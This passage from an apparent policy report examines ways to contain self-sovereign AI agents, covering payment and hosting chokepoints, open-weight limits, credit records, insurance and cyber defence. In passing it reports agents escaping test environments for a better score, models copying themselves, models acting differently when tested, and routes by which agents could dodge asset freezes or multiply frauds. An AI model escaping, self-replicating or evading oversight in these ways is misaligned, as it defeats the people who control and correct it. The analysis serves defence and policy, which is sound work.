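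Model suppliers could stop an agent faster, as events in June 2026 showed. The Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, reportedly giving it as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that access to Fable 5 returned after 19 days, and concludes that the United States has no clear, public process for restricting a privately developed model. A supplier that can't identify its foreign customers may also be unable to identify agents without operators.

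Hadfield and colleagues propose that AI companies train their models to refuse dealings in cryptocurrency unless a human has authorised them, a rule that needs no customer check. This might stop an escaped agent running on an unmodified model, but not an agent whose builder had retrained an open-weight model, or one that bought inference from a supplier that hadn't adopted the rule.

The law is already fairly strict at currency exchanges. American exchanges must identify their customers and report suspicious transactions, and from July 2027 EU law will ban anonymous accounts at crypto companies. Hadfield and colleagues discuss extending identity checks across the rest of the economy but think this would be onerous and hard to do effectively. An agent can avoid exchanges by earning and spending the same cryptocurrency, by trading through software on a blockchain, or by paying a person to exchange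 money for it.

Issuers of stablecoins can freeze tokens after they leave the exchange. The GENIUS Act of July 2025, which takes effect by 18 January 2027, requires issuers in the United States to be able to block or freeze tokens when they receive a lawful order. Ball's plan would add a blacklist of agents. But a freeze works only on money still in stablecoins when the order arrives. If an agent cost $1 an hour to run, kept one day's running costs in stablecoins and held its savings in bitcoin, it would lose $24.

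Payment networks such as Visa and Mastercard have the best-developed plans. Mastercard describes a model in which machine-readable permissions limit what an agent may do, with checks throughout the process and not only at payment. Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, has announced work on specifications for agent payments, led by members from the two card companies. Banks already have to identify the person or company behind a card, and an agent with no user has nobody to grant it permissions. But such an agent could borrow a person's card or pay in stablecoins.

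Hadfield and colleagues also suggest limits on which transactions agents can make and procedures for freezing rogue agents' accounts. They warn that if the limits are too strict, agents may move to cryptocurrency, where there is less oversight and nobody can reverse a payment. Regulators have more basic difficulties. Participants at a meeting reported in Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) said there was still no workable definition of a payment by an agent, and several asked how much such payments differ from existing products.

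These chokepoints can be useful even if some agents get past them. If stricter checks left an agent with only a few willing hosts, those hosts could charge more. In the earlier example, agents with a total income of $1 million a week could support about 5,950 copies at $168 each, but only about 2,980 at double the price. The rules would work like a tax on agents without operators, though agents with more profitable crimes could pay it more easily.

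### The recommendations in *Sovereign Agents*

Ben Hayum's November 2026 report for CNAS concentrates on prevention, but it also tells the United States to prepare for prevention to fail and to limit what sovereign agents could then do. According to Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control* and Novosti, its eight recommendations include:

- tests by AI developers and government agencies for sovereign agents;
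- secure environments in which researchers can study how such agents behave;
- a working group of public bodies and private companies;
- new laws to strengthen chokepoints, including identity checks, cybersecurity and payment systems;
- American leadership of an international effort to limit the release of open-weight models;
- liability for people who release sovereign agents, covering the harm that the agents do.

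RepliBench and the Palisade Research experiments measured whether a model could copy itself when asked. Tests for sovereign behaviour would have to measure whether a model starts seeking money, compute or copies of itself when these would help with its task but it has not been told to seek them. Even if a test found no such behaviour, the result would be hard to trust, because the outputs of some newer models more often mention being tested, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

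Even in a secure environment, an agent might escape. OpenAI's agents got out of a test in pursuit of a good score, and an agent told to survive would have a stronger reason to get out. Researchers could reduce the danger by using weak models and machines with no network connection, but they might then learn less about strong models on the open internet.

Hadfield and colleagues suggest that AI companies publish a "model deployment card" every quarter, reporting how their models behaved in real use, including any attempts to escape. This evidence would be easier to collect because the companies already have most of it. Regular publication might have alerted outsiders to the problems at OpenAI in May and June 2026, if OpenAI had recognised them as escapes at the time.

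The alliance that contained the Conficker worm is a good precedent for the working group. Liability is harder to make effective. The proposed AI Agent Accountability Act would make some operators and developers liable, but somebody who releases an agent anonymously can ignore both the bill and Hayum's recommendation. Both would have more influence over the well-funded people who have told Ball they plan to release swarms, because those people have money and reputations to lose.

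### Whether to limit open weights

Limits on open-weight models are probably the most disputed of Hayum's recommendations. No model supplier can cut off an agent that has its own copy of the weights. Limiting releases would make the other chokepoints more effective, but only against future models. The Qwen models that copied themselves in Palisade's tests are already on many computers.

The United States could not impose such limits alone, because the most popular open-weight models are Chinese. Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that Chinese models, most of them open-weight, accounted for close to 60% of the text processed through OpenRouter. They also report that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, scored within three points of the best closed American model on a widely used index. Washington was then considering restrictions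 on American companies' use of these models but had not agreed on what to do. Such restrictions wouldn't affect an agent that downloaded the weights itself.

An international agreement looks a little more likely than it did in the summer. Chinese president Xi Jinping praised open-source AI in July, but in November his government announced draft export controls that CNAS interprets as a possible move away from open-weight releases.

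Ball draws the opposite conclusion from the same danger. He thinks self-sovereign agents will appear whatever governments do, so he finds it plausible that people should want more open-weight models to defend themselves. The best evidence for this is the July attack on Hugging Face, which commercial models refused to analyse and an open-weight model analysed in hours. Companies could prevent such refusals by giving trusted defenders special access to closed models. But a small hospital or school might not have applied for access before it was attacked, and it might not want to send records of the intrusion to another company.

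Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that American AI companies release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once the models have passed independent risk evaluations. In return, the companies would get the protection from antitrust law that they want so that they can cooperate on security. The institute cites tests in which Chinese models were much easier to manipulate than American ones.

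Evaluators could include self-replication among the risks they test for, and approve a model that is good at reading logs but poor at installing itself on other machines. These two abilities may be hard to separate, though, because both depend on skill with software. Evaluators would also have to test the model after trying to retrain it, since a self-sovereign agent's builder could also retrain it.

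### Credit records and insurance

P. A. Lopez proposes an AI credit system for agents that have already lost their owners, rather than destroying them all or waiting for philosophers to settle whether they are sentient. The AI Rights Institute, which Lopez founded, argues in *What We Believe and What We Don't Believe* that people behave well partly because a bad reputation makes it harder to get work, loans and insurance. An AI system needs compute much as a person needs food, so a host that checked reputations could make good behaviour a condition of survival. The institute is building a reputation tracker called RNWY and suggests that people who supply computing to malicious agents could be liable for the damage.

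Experian, the credit-reporting company, already has a scheme that links agents to verified people and scores their behaviour. theCUBE Research objects that a business depends on another company if its agents can't work without that company's score. The scheme's first step would fail for a self-sovereign agent, which has no verified person to link to.

A good record deters an agent from cheating only if losing the record would cost more than cheating would bring in. Suppose a good record lets an agent earn $100 a week more than a newcomer, and a replacement takes a year to build. Losing the record would cost at most about $5,200, so a $10,000 fraud would still pay. A credit system could address this by limiting how much anyone entrusts to an agent, for example to $1,000 until the agent has behaved well for several years.

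An agent with a good record could also copy itself fifty times overnight. If each copy inherited the record, the copies could commit fifty $10,000 frauds before anyone reported the first. The copies would therefore have to share one credit limit, and the system would need a way to recognize them as copies. This would be hard if agents could shed their identities.

Insurance would leave the judgement to a company that loses money when it is wrong. Chaffer and colleagues regard insurance as a way to price trust, though they say it needs reliable identities and courts or arbitrators to work. An insurer could require an agent to keep records, cap its spending and accept a shutdown command, and could charge more after each complaint. If expected claims came to $7.50 a week, as estimated earlier, a lawful agent with a $32 surplus could afford cover. The most useful effect of insurance may be that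 an agent that accepted a shutdown command from its insurer would no longer be fully self-sovereign.

An agent that supports itself by fraud would not apply for insurance, but credit records and insurance can make honest work more attractive to agents that might otherwise turn to crime. They also give businesses a reason to turn away agents that lack them.

### Defending ordinary systems

Stronger defences work against every attacker, whether a self-sovereign agent, a human criminal or a company's escaped test agent. In the earlier example comparing fraud with blogging, an agent kept $3,900 from each successful ten-hour fraud attempt. If one attempt in 100 succeeded, it would average $39 per attempt, compared with about $12 for ten hours of blogging. If better defences cut the success rate to one in 1,000, the average would fall to $3.90 and blogging would pay better. This could affect the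 agent's choice even if it did not fear punishment or carry an ID.

Much of the work needed to control such agents is familiar, since controlling access and monitoring what software does are, as CNAS points out, long-standing concerns. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) want the European Union to develop a strategy for real-time monitoring, invest in AI defences and become less dependent on American models.

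CSIS's *Red Kraken* urges the US Congress to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act for the long term instead of through short extensions, and to pass other laws that connect federal warnings with local defence. It cites the Guaranteeing Universal Access to Cybersecurity Act, a June 2026 bill that would increase federal funding. Local help matters most to the schools, hospitals and water systems that are slow to patch their software.

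Chan and colleagues suggest adding ways to undo an agent's actions. Such a "rollback" might cancel an order or restore deleted files, and unlike an agent ID, it is useful even if few others adopt it. It could not recover a bitcoin payment. Technical defences do less against a confidence trick, in which the victim sends the money willingly, so banks and exchanges would also have to delay suspicious payments.

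Spending on defence is also the easiest proposal to justify while nobody knows how many self-sovereign agents there will be. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues favour measures that cost little or bring clear benefits even if the feared risks never arrive. These include technology that helps society withstand and recover from disruption caused by AI. Patching a hospital's computers, for example, also makes it safer from existing criminals.

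The table gives the position of each proposal in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Agents it reaches | Who must act | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | Mainly lawful agents that hosts can find | Legislatures, hosts | No regulation in force addresses these agents, according to ITWeb |
| Agent IDs | Agents that want to deal with services requiring an ID | Standards bodies, registries, online services | ANS launched in November; no general requirement |
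| Blacklisting and asset freezes | Identified agents with assets that someone can freeze | Courts, registries, stablecoin issuers, exchanges | Issuers already freeze tokens; no blacklist of agents |
| Cloud hosting checks | Agents that rent from regulated hosts | Governments, cloud companies | US identity checks on foreign customers proposed in 2024 |
| Model supplier controls | Agents that buy inference or run on unmodified models | AI companies, governments | One export-control order, lifted after 19 days |
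| Exchange identity checks | Agents that convert cryptocurrency through regulated exchanges | Exchanges, financial regulators | In force for human and corporate customers |
| Payment network permissions | Agents that use cards or bank accounts | Card networks, banks | Specifications in development |
| Tests for sovereign behaviour | Agents still under a developer's control | AI companies, government agencies | Replication tests exist; Hayum recommends more |
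| Limits on open weights | Agents that would run on future open models | The United States, China and other governments | Under debate in Washington; draft export controls in Beijing |
| Liability for releasers | Agents whose releasers courts can identify | Legislatures, courts | Bill announced in the US Senate |
| Credit records and insurance | Agents that want lawful customers | Credit bureaus, insurers, hosts | Early reputation systems, mostly for agents with human owners |
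| Stronger defence | All agents, and human attackers | Every organisation online, with public funding for the weakest | Under way, but uneven |
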